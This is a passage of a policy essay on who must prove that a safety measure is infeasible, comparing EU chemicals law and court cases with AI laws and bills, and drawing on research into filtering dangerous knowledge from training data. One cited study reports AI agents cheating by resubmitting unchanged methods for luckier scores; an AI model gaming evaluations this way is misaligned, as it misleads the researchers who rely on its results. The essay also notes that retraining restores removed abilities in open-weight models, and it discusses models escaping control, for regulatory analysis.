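Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, once a substance of very high concern is on a special list and its deadline has passed, nobody may sell or use it without authorisation from the European Commission. A company that cannot show adequate control of the risk can get authorisation only by showing that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. The second condition is an infeasibility claim, because the company is saying that it or its customers cannot switch.

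The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021) dealt with such a claim about two lead pigments, one yellow and one red, used in paint for road markings, bridges and machinery. The pigments can cause cancer and harm reproduction, and a ban on them was due to take effect in May 2015. A Dutch company, DCC Maastricht, applied for permission to keep selling them for six uses. During the review, two member states and Norway reported that nobody on their territory used the pigments for yellow road markings, and one of those states had banned that use 20 years earlier. The Commission still authorised all six uses in September 2016.

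Sweden sued, arguing that it had managed without such paints for 30 years, according to *Media reaction* (2021), a statement by the environmental law group ClientEarth. Sweden was offering an existence proof, a working example of something that others say is impossible, like the benzol blends sold in Baltimore in the 1920s.

In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in case T-837/16. It held that if it remains uncertain whether alternatives are available, the applicant has not met its burden and cannot receive an authorisation. The European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020) explains that, under the judgment, a suitable alternative must be safer, feasible and available in the EU rather than only in a laboratory. An applicant that cannot use such an alternative may still get an authorisation by submitting a plan and a timetable for switching.

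That rule separates "nobody can do this" from "we can't do this yet", two claims that AI developers could easily blur. A small developer might truthfully say that it lacks the staff to run a safeguard that its larger rivals already use. Under the REACH approach, it would have to say when and how it will adopt the safeguard.

The Commission appealed. It accepted that the applicant had the burden of proof but said the General Court had set an impossible standard, since all scientific assessments involve some uncertainty. The Court of Justice disagreed with that reading and said that nobody had to prove the absence of alternatives with absolute certainty. The Commission could grant an authorisation if it had examined enough reliable information and the remaining uncertainties were negligible. This is still a much higher standard than the ordinary civil one of more likely than not. An applicant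 that left a 20 percent chance of a suitable alternative would meet the civil standard, but a 20 percent chance is hard to describe as negligible.

The Commission had tried to manage its doubts by authorising the pigments only where nothing else would perform as well, and by telling the company's customers to report on alternatives by June 2017. The Court held that the first condition merely repeated the legal test, and that the second asked for proof after the authorisation had been granted, when the law requires a regulator to settle the question first.

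The Commission also defended its decision by saying it had treated any alternative with lower performance as unsuitable. The Court said such a rule would be unlawful, because the regulation exists to replace dangerous substances, and insisting on no loss of performance would often prevent that. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would have to show that the speed or usefulness its model loses to a safeguard is too large a loss to accept, not just that there is some loss.

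The pigments stayed on the market even after the courts annulled the Commission's authorisation. Because DCC Maastricht had applied on time, REACH let it keep selling until the Commission made a decision. Annulment alone would have restored that right and removed the annual caps of 2,100 tonnes of yellow pigment and 900 tonnes of red. The General Court had overlooked this and believed it was stopping sales. The Court of Justice therefore kept the unlawful authorisation in effect, caps included, until the Commission decided again. The European Commission (2022) refused the application that March, nearly seven years after the original deadline. The company had the burden of proof and eventually lost, but the delay let it keep selling in the meantime.

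The burden also matters less if the official applying it is easily persuaded. Hunter (2021), in *Legal trouble brings chemical burns for European Commission*, reported that the Commission had rejected only a few of almost 200 applications. Hunter was writing for a federation of environmental groups, and the refusal rate could be low partly because companies with weak cases did not apply. But in the pigment case, the Commission approved an application while it still had doubts. In 2023 the Court of Justice annulled parts of another authorisation, for the carcinogen chromium trioxide (Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice annuls authorisation for use of chromium trioxide*).

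### The same doubt under each rule

Suppose a regulator orders a developer to reach the SL5 security standard within two years, and the experts at the hearing are evenly divided. Under the *International Harvester* approach, the developer can point out that nobody has built an SL5 facility, and it will probably win unless the regulator shows that its forecast is reliable. Under *Steelworkers*, a credible design that firms could refine in time may be enough to uphold the order, and the developer would have to seek relief later. The developer would lose if it were on trial under a rule like section 40 or needed an authorisation under a rule like REACH.

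| Rule | Who produces evidence | Who must persuade | Standard | Who loses if doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International Harvester*: one-year delay | Carmakers produce test data; the EPA explains its forecast | Carmakers on whether technology is unavailable; the EPA on whether its forecast is reliable | More likely than not for carmakers; a reasoned presentation for the EPA | Carmakers if their own data leave the doubt; the EPA if the doubt is about its forecast |
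| Section 40: criminal trial | Prosecution on the risk; the accused on what was practicable | The same | Beyond reasonable doubt for the prosecution; more likely than not for the accused | The accused, on what was practicable |
| *Steelworkers*: limit for an industry | OSHA, which may use industry data | OSHA | A reasonable possibility for the typical firm, with substantial evidence | Employers, once OSHA has shown that possibility |
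| *Steelworkers*: relief for one firm | The employer | The employer | Enough to overcome the presumption of feasibility, which is weaker where OSHA's evidence was thin | The employer |
| REACH: authorisation | The applicant; others may contribute, and the Commission must check | The applicant | No more than negligible uncertainty | The applicant |

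## Where AI rules place the burden now

The Clean Air Act of 1970, section 40 and REACH each specify who must prove what is feasible, but most recent AI laws and bills do not. They require developers to document how they manage risk, and some limit a duty to what is feasible or proportionate. They rarely set out what happens when a developer says it cannot adopt a measure and the regulator disagrees.

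We can tell where a rule places the burden of proof by asking four questions. Must the developer prove that its system is safe? Must it justify leaving out a safety measure? Who loses if the evidence is unclear? Can the regulator demand the data?

### The EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The longest list of duties covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must manage its risks, prepare technical documentation and declare that the system conforms to the Act. For many of these systems the provider assesses conformity itself. Several duties have limits, including one in Article 50 that also covers systems outside the high-risk category:

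| Article | Duty | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Eliminate or reduce risks through design | As far as technically feasible |
| 10 | Use data that is complete and free of errors | To the best extent possible |
| 14 | Build in the means for people to oversee the system | When technically feasible; the means must be proportionate |
| 15 | Make the system resilient to errors and faults | As resilient as possible |
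| 17 | Run a quality management system | In proportion to the size of the provider |
| 50 | Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | As far as technically feasible, considering cost and the state of the art |

Under Articles 9 and 14, a provider can argue that a measure is technically infeasible, and under Article 50 it can also cite costs. A company that leaves its chatbot's text unmarked could argue that no reliable mark exists for short passages, or that adding one costs too much. Those claims need different evidence, but Article 50 puts both in one clause.

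Providers bear much of the burden of production. Their documentation must explain the trade-offs they made when choosing technical solutions. Authorities can demand the records they need to check conformity, and the source code if documents and tests are not enough.

The feasibility clauses do not assign the burden of persuasion. Suppose a company sells hiring software that a supervisor cannot interrupt, and says that nobody could make such a system interruptible. An inspector disagrees, and the experts are divided. Under section 40, the company would lose. The AI Act requires the company to demonstrate conformity, which suggests that it would lose there too. But an authority that wanted to fine the company would ordinarily have to prove an infringement, which suggests that the company would win, so a court would have to decide between the two readings.

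The Act is clearer about general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if the developer trained it with more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer that disagrees must substantiate its case, or the European Commission will reject it. Developers of these models must evaluate them, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can rely on an approved code of practice or a recognised European standard to show that they comply. A developer that follows neither must do so by other adequate means. That puts the burden on Meta, which refused to sign the code in July 2025.

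Under the code, a signatory sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and does not go ahead with a model that fails them. It must also generally let qualified outsiders evaluate the model, and can say that none were available only after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. If it finds none, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

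Since August 2, 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to demand documents, test a general-purpose model itself, and order a developer to mitigate a risk or withdraw the model. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. In September 2026 Stanciuc wrote that Brussels had "just agreed to thin out" its system of tests and assessments.

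The Commission justified the delay by arguing that companies could not comply before the standards existed. In 1972, carmakers that wanted another year had to apply for it and show good faith. The Commission's proposal would instead give the extra time to every provider, including any that could already comply.

### Three state laws built on published promises

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious incidents, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

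Under SB 53, a developer does not have to prove that a model is safe, and the state cannot block a release for lack of proof. The developer also does not have to justify leaving out a measure it never promised in its framework. If it materially changes the framework, however, it must publish its reasons within 30 days. A company that drops a security target because nobody can reach it therefore has to explain why, so cautious lawyers may advise companies to promise less in the first place.

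*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the approach as a way to produce evidence for later rules. The state trusts developers to design their own safeguards, because they have much of the expertise, and then checks what they report. This is close to the process regulation that Casper and colleagues favour. But the checks depend on how much the reports contain, and SB 53 mostly gives the state summaries rather than a general right to the underlying data. Singer and colleagues accept that California will need stronger evaluation and better incident reports.

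New York's legislature originally went further. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could then have disputed whether a missing safeguard was feasible, since whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on what people can do to reduce it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops the ban and relies on frameworks and reporting, as California's does.

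As of early June 2026, the Illinois legislature had recently passed a similar bill, SB 315. It differs mainly in requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. An outside auditor may find evidence that a developer would not have volunteered, but auditing does not settle whose view prevails when the two disagree about what is possible.

The federal government has tried to displace state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order called on federal agencies to begin this work, but they had not produced the expected documents by April 1, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. The Justice Department did intervene against a different kind of AI law in Colorado, and *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that a court blocked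 enforcement three days later. In October 2026 the three frontier laws still stood, and the bills before Congress were the main threat to them.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

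The bill repeats most of SB 53 and adds a test of whether a developer's precautions are adequate. They are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. The test applies to the model as a whole and does not cover whether any particular safeguard is feasible.

This test can let a developer leave out a cheap and feasible safeguard. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $10 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. A $50 million safeguard would halve the risk and so save $1 billion on average, but the model passes the test without it. If the expected loss were $12 billion, the model would fail even if the developer proved that no safeguard existed.

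Licensed outside organisations would apply the test to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These verifiers could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems. They would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The Commerce Department could obtain the full report and the material behind it.

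Suppose the verifier recommends a monitoring system and the developer answers that nobody can build one. The bill penalises a developer that fails to answer, but it does not make rejecting a recommendation a violation. It also does not specify who has to prove that the system is feasible. It does direct the department to write rules on the circumstances "mandating corrective action", and those rules could assign the burden of proof.

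The bill explicitly puts the burden of proof on the verifier when a model it verified turns out to have inadequate precautions. The verifier loses its licence unless it shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer failed to act. A verifier that doubts whether a safeguard is feasible therefore has a reason to recommend it anyway. Developers will sometimes have good grounds for refusing, so the bill needs a procedure for hearing their objections.

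The government's strongest power is an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce could use to suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That term covers certain threats of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could last 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would "bear the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding.

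This burden is lighter than it looks. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", and the Secretary has to show only a risk, not that a catastrophe would happen. The Secretary may appoint the hearing officer. A court could overturn a final order only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The bill also lets the Secretary issue an order even if no corrective action is available, so a developer could not keep a dangerous model in use by proving that nobody knows how to make it safe.

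A developer could later ask the Secretary to lift the order, arguing that the risk had passed. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer, but the bill does not specify who must prove that the risk is gone.

Criticism of the bill has come mainly from people who want it to do more. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Obernolte, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), argues that the bill concentrates on the largest developers and gives them clear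 rules. The bill is less clear about what happens when a developer and its verifier disagree.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, but the July bill sets no end date. If Congress passed it, a state could not fill the gap by making developers justify omitted safeguards to an auditor.

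### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft, last edited on September 29, has a computing threshold of 10^25 operations and a revenue test of $500 million (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). Like the FRONTIER Act, it sets the threshold for harm at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. But the bills differ sharply over who has to be convinced.

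Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to suspend a model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the department would have to persuade the court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and that it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. An order could last 45 days.

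Suppose the department's experts think a model could escape its developer's control within weeks, the developer's experts disagree, and both sides have reasonable arguments. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model, and a court would probably uphold the order if the Secretary's reasoning was sound. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge who could not decide between the experts would probably deny the petition, and the model would stay in use.

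The draft also requires the court to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that it does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. In the earlier comparison of mistakes, this would mean counting *K* but not *H*. A defender could answer that the threshold of $1 billion or 50 people already accounts for *H*, but the threshold treats a $1 billion accident and a far larger catastrophe alike, while the harm counted against an order has no limit.

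Evaluators would only have to register with the department. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, and developers could not tie evaluators' pay to the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act's licences partly address that problem. Hashim also criticises the draft because the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Since infeasibility claims go out of date, a regulator needs some way to update its rules.

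There is a serious argument for involving a court. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from a capricious executive branch, and the company had reason to worry. It was challenging the government's decision to label it a "supply chain risk" and won a preliminary victory in March 2026. An official who can suspend a model and then appoint the person who hears the appeal could use that power against a disfavoured company. An independent judge could prevent this while giving weight to the department's technical findings, as the D.C. Circuit did with OSHA's.

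The draft also differs from what Anthropic asked for in public. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted the government to have legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases. Anthony Cimino, head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to critics that the draft put existing ideas into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that when a company circulates a bill, it shows lawmakers what it wants them to pass. Cimino also said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. Hashim credits the draft with provisions on security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research that are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

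### Tests before release, and bans

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for rules including "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment". A gate could put the burden of persuasion on developers, because they could not release a model until it passed. This depends largely on who decides whether a model has passed. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to become the government's main testing centre. But Pielemeier and colleagues point out that OpenAI has not said whether the centre should be able to stop a release. Without that power, developers would have to produce test results but would not have to persuade anyone.

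Stanciuc is sceptical for another reason: a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI answers that the rules would bind it as well as its competitors. It had also backed four California bills, on subjects including independent evaluation and standards for auditors. Newsom signed two of them on September 8.

Other developers would divide the burden differently. In 2023 Microsoft proposed that a regulator license the most capable models before release, so an applicant could not release its model if the regulator remained in doubt. Meta rejects review before release and instead proposes giving the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Meta's plan would give the government plenty of evidence but would not require the company to convince it at any point.

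Two Senate bills are stricter than the FRONTIER Act. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's 2025 Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it had not become law by early December. The bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits.

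Under a ban, a developer gains nothing by proving that a safeguard is infeasible, because no safeguard would make the system legal. The dispute is then about whether the system has the banned traits. Reason magazine objected in November that the Sanders and Casar bill would criminalise AI that people already use. If so, the list of banned traits would matter more than any burden of proof. The same month, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

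### The missing rule on infeasibility

| Rule | Must the developer prove safety? | Must it justify leaving out a measure? | Who loses if the evidence is unclear? | Can the regulator demand data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | It must show conformity, often through its own assessment | It must document trade-offs | Not stated for feasibility | Yes, including source code as a last resort |
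| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | It must show that it complies, through the code or by other means | Partly, under the code | The developer, if it disputes the presumption of systemic risk or uses other means; not stated for a single safeguard | Yes, including access to the model |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | No | Only when it changes its framework | The state, if it alleges a violation | Mostly reports and summaries |
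| FRONTIER Act | No, but a verifier judges the largest developers | It must answer the verifier | Commerce, at an emergency hearing; not stated for a recommended safeguard | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft | No, but evaluators check its models | No such duty reported | Commerce, in court | Evaluators report imminent risks |

These rules place more of the burden of production on developers than the makers of leaded gasoline ever bore. They place the burden of persuasion on developers much less often, and none has a general rule on who must prove that a particular safeguard is infeasible. The EU's lawmakers could have written such a rule, since they required developers to prove that a model above the computing threshold poses no systemic risk.

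When a law doesn't assign the burden of proof, it usually falls on the party asking for a penalty or an order, which under these laws is the government. A developer that says a safeguard is impossible may therefore win because nobody can show otherwise, even if it has barely looked. Congress could prevent that without making developers prove that their models are safe. The FRONTIER Act already directs the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. These could require a developer that rejects a verifier's recommendation to list the methods it tried and explain how each one failed.

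## Testing a claim that a measure cannot be done

A developer that lists the methods it tried can still mislead a regulator, because the list may leave out the promising methods or describe half-hearted attempts. To test a technical claim, a regulator should ask for six things:

1. the methods the developer tried, and any it considered but did not try;
2. the effort it spent on each, in staff time, money and computing power;
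3. the full results, including failed runs;
4. the performance level the measure had to reach, and how far short each method fell;
5. internal documents about alternatives;
6. data from suppliers and rivals.

The order matters because the developer commits to an account of its search before the regulator compares that account with internal documents and outside data.

### The developer's own search

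Suppose a regulator tells a developer to keep knowledge about weapons of mass destruction out of its models by removing the relevant documents from the training data. The developer answers that nobody can do this without ruining the model's grasp of ordinary science. In August 2025, researchers at Anthropic published the kind of record that would help to test such a claim. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to find documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that used the least computation searched for a list of names, and one of those that used the most had a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge each document.

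An outside engineer can read a developer's list of the methods it tried and point out what is missing. But the developer can make the list misleading by adding methods that nobody expected to work, or by testing a weak version of a good one. For example, a filter trained on a few dozen labelled documents will make many mistakes, and the developer can then truthfully report that it tried filtering and got poor results. The regulator should ask why the developer chose each version and whether a better one was available at the time.

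The record of effort can show that a technical claim is really an economic one. In the Anthropic study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted a set of test documents best, scoring 0.96 out of 1. Running it over all the training data would have cost too much, so the researchers used a much smaller model that scored 0.94. A developer in that position could say that the most accurate sorting is expensive, but not that accurate sorting is impossible. Developers can also easily inflate their record of effort, for example by counting general research. A better guide is how much the same firm spent on a similarly difficult feature that it wanted to sell.

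Full results matter because one project can produce evidence for opposite conclusions. When Yanda Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the smaller model's decisions, the filter backfired, and the trained model did slightly better on questions about dangerous subjects than it would have with no filter. Using the smaller model alone cut accuracy on those questions from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on any test of harmless abilities. A developer that wanted to avoid filtering could have submitted only the first result.

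Scores also vary by chance. Suppose a method truly scores 50 on a test, its scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, and the regulator requires 60. A single run will pass about 2.3 percent of the time, but someone who runs the method 30 times has about an even chance of at least one pass. A supporter of the measure could report only that pass, just as an opponent could report only one bad run of a method that usually works.

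*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that AI agents proposed for making small models safer. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The researchers required each agent to describe its method in a document that it could not alter once the results came in. A regulator could require a developer's engineers to document their methods in the same way.

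A developer can also choose how to describe a shortfall. Random guessing on Anthropic's test scores 25 percent, and the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that. A developer could say with equal accuracy that the filter lowered the score by 2.9 points or that it removed a third of the model's score above chance. A regulator avoids this argument by naming the test and the required score in advance.

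A safety measure can appear to fail because the test is flawed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtering by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, examined a standard multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons and found that always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent. If a regulator had set a limit of 30 percent, a model that knew nothing about the subject could have exceeded it by 16 points, and its developer could have blamed the filter. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

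### What insiders and rivals know

Internal documents can show what a firm's engineers believed before anyone asked them to testify. In 1925, a regulator with access to the lead industry's letters would have learned that the industry's executives knew of a substitute.

AI developers disclose little about their training data. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." She attributed their silence to competition and worries about copyright. A firm that expects a regulator to ask for documents can discuss alternatives aloud rather than in writing, or hide the useful pages among thousands of others. But engineers need budget requests and experiment logs for their own work, so a regulator should ask for those specifically.

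Data from rivals may show that one of them already does what the developer calls impossible. When OpenAI released an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) in 2025, it wrote that it had filtered harmful content out of the training data, in particular hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. According to Fortune, it reused filters it had built for GPT-4o. A rival that called such filtering impossible would have to account for OpenAI's report. But O'Brien and colleagues complain that developers who mention filtering do not say precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the outcome. OpenAI's statement is therefore evidence that a large developer can run a filter, but much weaker evidence that the filter works.

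Practice also varies among developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data but leaves filters tailored to individual harms to future work. A regulator that asked only Beam's developer could conclude that the industry had not yet developed such tailored filters.

Suppliers and rivals have their own interests, so a regulator should ask them for raw measurements, as it would ask the developer. A supplier has a product to sell, and a rival that already uses a measure may want everyone else to pay for it too. Rivals may also have agreed to delay a measure, as the Justice Department alleged of the carmakers in 1969.

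### Existence proofs and OpenAI's copyright claim

An existence proof refutes the claim that nobody can do something, but it may not show that a particular firm can. The example may be smaller than the system the regulator wants to change, work less well, or depend on something another firm lacks, like the converter in the EPA's imaginary General Motors car. A claim OpenAI made to the British Parliament shows how much an existence proof can settle. The claim was about copyright, not safety, but other researchers later attempted much of what OpenAI had called impossible.

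In 2023, a House of Lords committee asked what options there were for building language models without copyrighted data. OpenAI replied in its *written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024), dated December 5, 2023, that it "would be impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials."

Taken literally, the claim is close to true but not very informative. As OpenAI pointed out, copyright covers almost everything people write, including forum posts and software code, so a model trained only on text whose owners had all given permission would still use copyrighted material. OpenAI told the committee that it licensed some of its data, but it did not answer the useful question of whether a developer could manage without *unlicensed* text. The only alternative it described was public domain books and drawings more than a century old, which it said "might yield an interesting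 experiment" but would not meet people's needs. This was a weak version of the measure, and OpenAI dismissed it without reporting any test.

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested a much stronger version. They collected about eight terabytes of text that was in the public domain or licensed for anyone to use, change and share. The text came from 30 sources, including research papers, code, patents, court decisions, parliamentary debates and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They excluded sources where they could not be confident that the copyright owner had chosen the licence. After removing duplicates and poor-quality text, they used the remaining 1.8 terabytes to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters.

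| Model | Training tokens | Average score on 11 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 |
| Comma (first model) | 1 trillion | 54.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 |
| Comma (second model) | 2 trillion | 57.4 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 |

All the models in the table except Comma learned from unlicensed text. Given the same amount of training, Comma roughly matched them. It did better than the Llama models at programming but worse on some tests of common sense, perhaps because few personal blogs and hobby sites carry open licences.

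The study also shows how a weak test of feasibility can mislead. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on several datasets. A model trained on FineWeb, a good unlicensed collection of web pages, averaged 43.7 on seven benchmarks. Three older openly licensed datasets produced averages between 36.2 and 37.6, and the Comma data produced 40.8. A developer that had tried only the worst of the older datasets would have reported that doing without unlicensed text lowered the average by 7.5 points. With the Comma data the loss was 2.9 points, so about three-fifths of the apparent loss came from choosing a poor dataset.

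Comma shows that such a model can be more than a curiosity, but it does not disprove what OpenAI said about leading models. When OpenAI wrote to the committee, the leading models included its own GPT-4, and Comma is comparable to much smaller models from the same year. It is also far behind newer models. On one set of programming problems, the first Comma model scored 36.5 percent and Qwen3 8B scored 94.5 percent.

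Qwen3 was also trained on 18 to 36 times as many tokens, so this gap does not show that open text would fail at a larger scale. The supply of text is a more serious problem. At roughly four bytes per token, 1.8 terabytes is about 460 billion tokens, or about an eightieth of what Qwen3 was trained on. To reach two trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. The supply is growing, since about half of the original collection dates from 2020 or later. Developers can also buy licences for more text, and if they could buy enough, the dispute would be about cost.

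OpenAI's claim was therefore neither proved nor refuted in 2025. The company had reported no test of the best alternative, and the best alternative anyone had built did not reach the level the company had named. Whichever side had the burden of persuasion would have lost, though for OpenAI this is only probable.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Filtering training data is a better test case for a safety measure. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that never learned about a dangerous subject would be harder to misuse than one trained not to discuss it. They used harmless knowledge related to biological weapons as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

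The filter had two stages. A program first looked for terms from a list, and any document with at least two of them went to a small AI model that judged whether it was really about the subject. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42 percent of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36 percent in the final part. A milder version used both stages in the final part and removed only 4.96 percent there, which kept more ordinary science in the data.

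The AI model's share of the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test. They also withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining as the best earlier safeguards, most of which people can undo quickly.

Filtering also failed to stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so a model that can search the web may find what its developer removed. A second safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes the subject internally, helped with this, but no safeguard in the study withstood a combination of attacks. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise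 facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

They also reported that one of their own ideas failed. They had expected that training a model on false information about the subject would protect it further, but it brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. A regulator who asks for failed runs should expect to see results like this, and a record without any would be suspicious.

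These were small models that could not compete even with others of their size, and the tests were mostly multiple choice. A developer with a far larger model could reasonably say that the result might not carry over. However, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, weaken that objection somewhat. They removed medical knowledge as another harmless stand-in and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Their largest filtered models had the medical ability expected of unfiltered models trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. Removing individual tokens also did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents.

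*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. Performance on other proteins hardly changed.

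All these models are still much smaller than the leading ones. Only the companies that build the leading models can run the experiment at that scale, which is a good reason to give them the burden of production.

Anthropic raises a different objection, calling filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with fixed abilities, so a vaccine researcher loses access to the same knowledge as a terrorist. But Anthropic also reports that a developer can avoid this problem by confining the sensitive knowledge to a removable part of the model. Maiwald and colleagues explain that the developer could then offer the complete model to trusted users and the reduced one to everyone else. This second method weakens any claim that developers must choose between a dangerous model and one that lacks the knowledge legitimate researchers need.

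On this evidence, a developer would be wrong to say that nobody can remove a narrow body of knowledge without damaging the rest of a model, at least for models of up to about 7 billion parameters. It could more plausibly say that filtering does not make a published model permanently safe.

### A claim that has held up

That second statement is part of a broader infeasibility claim about open-weight models. The testable version is that no known method lets a developer publish a capable model's weights and still stop a skilled user with modest resources from restoring the abilities the developer removed.

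Maiwald and colleagues recently found that further training restored almost all of the performance their filters had removed, at modest cost. They call robust protection for open-weight models "an unsolved problem in AI safety." Other assessments from the preceding year are similar. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described the techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models as "immature". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which urges developers to invest in these safeguards, calls them "early-stage and technically demanding". In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorted the available safeguards into five groups, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, but still treated the problems as open.

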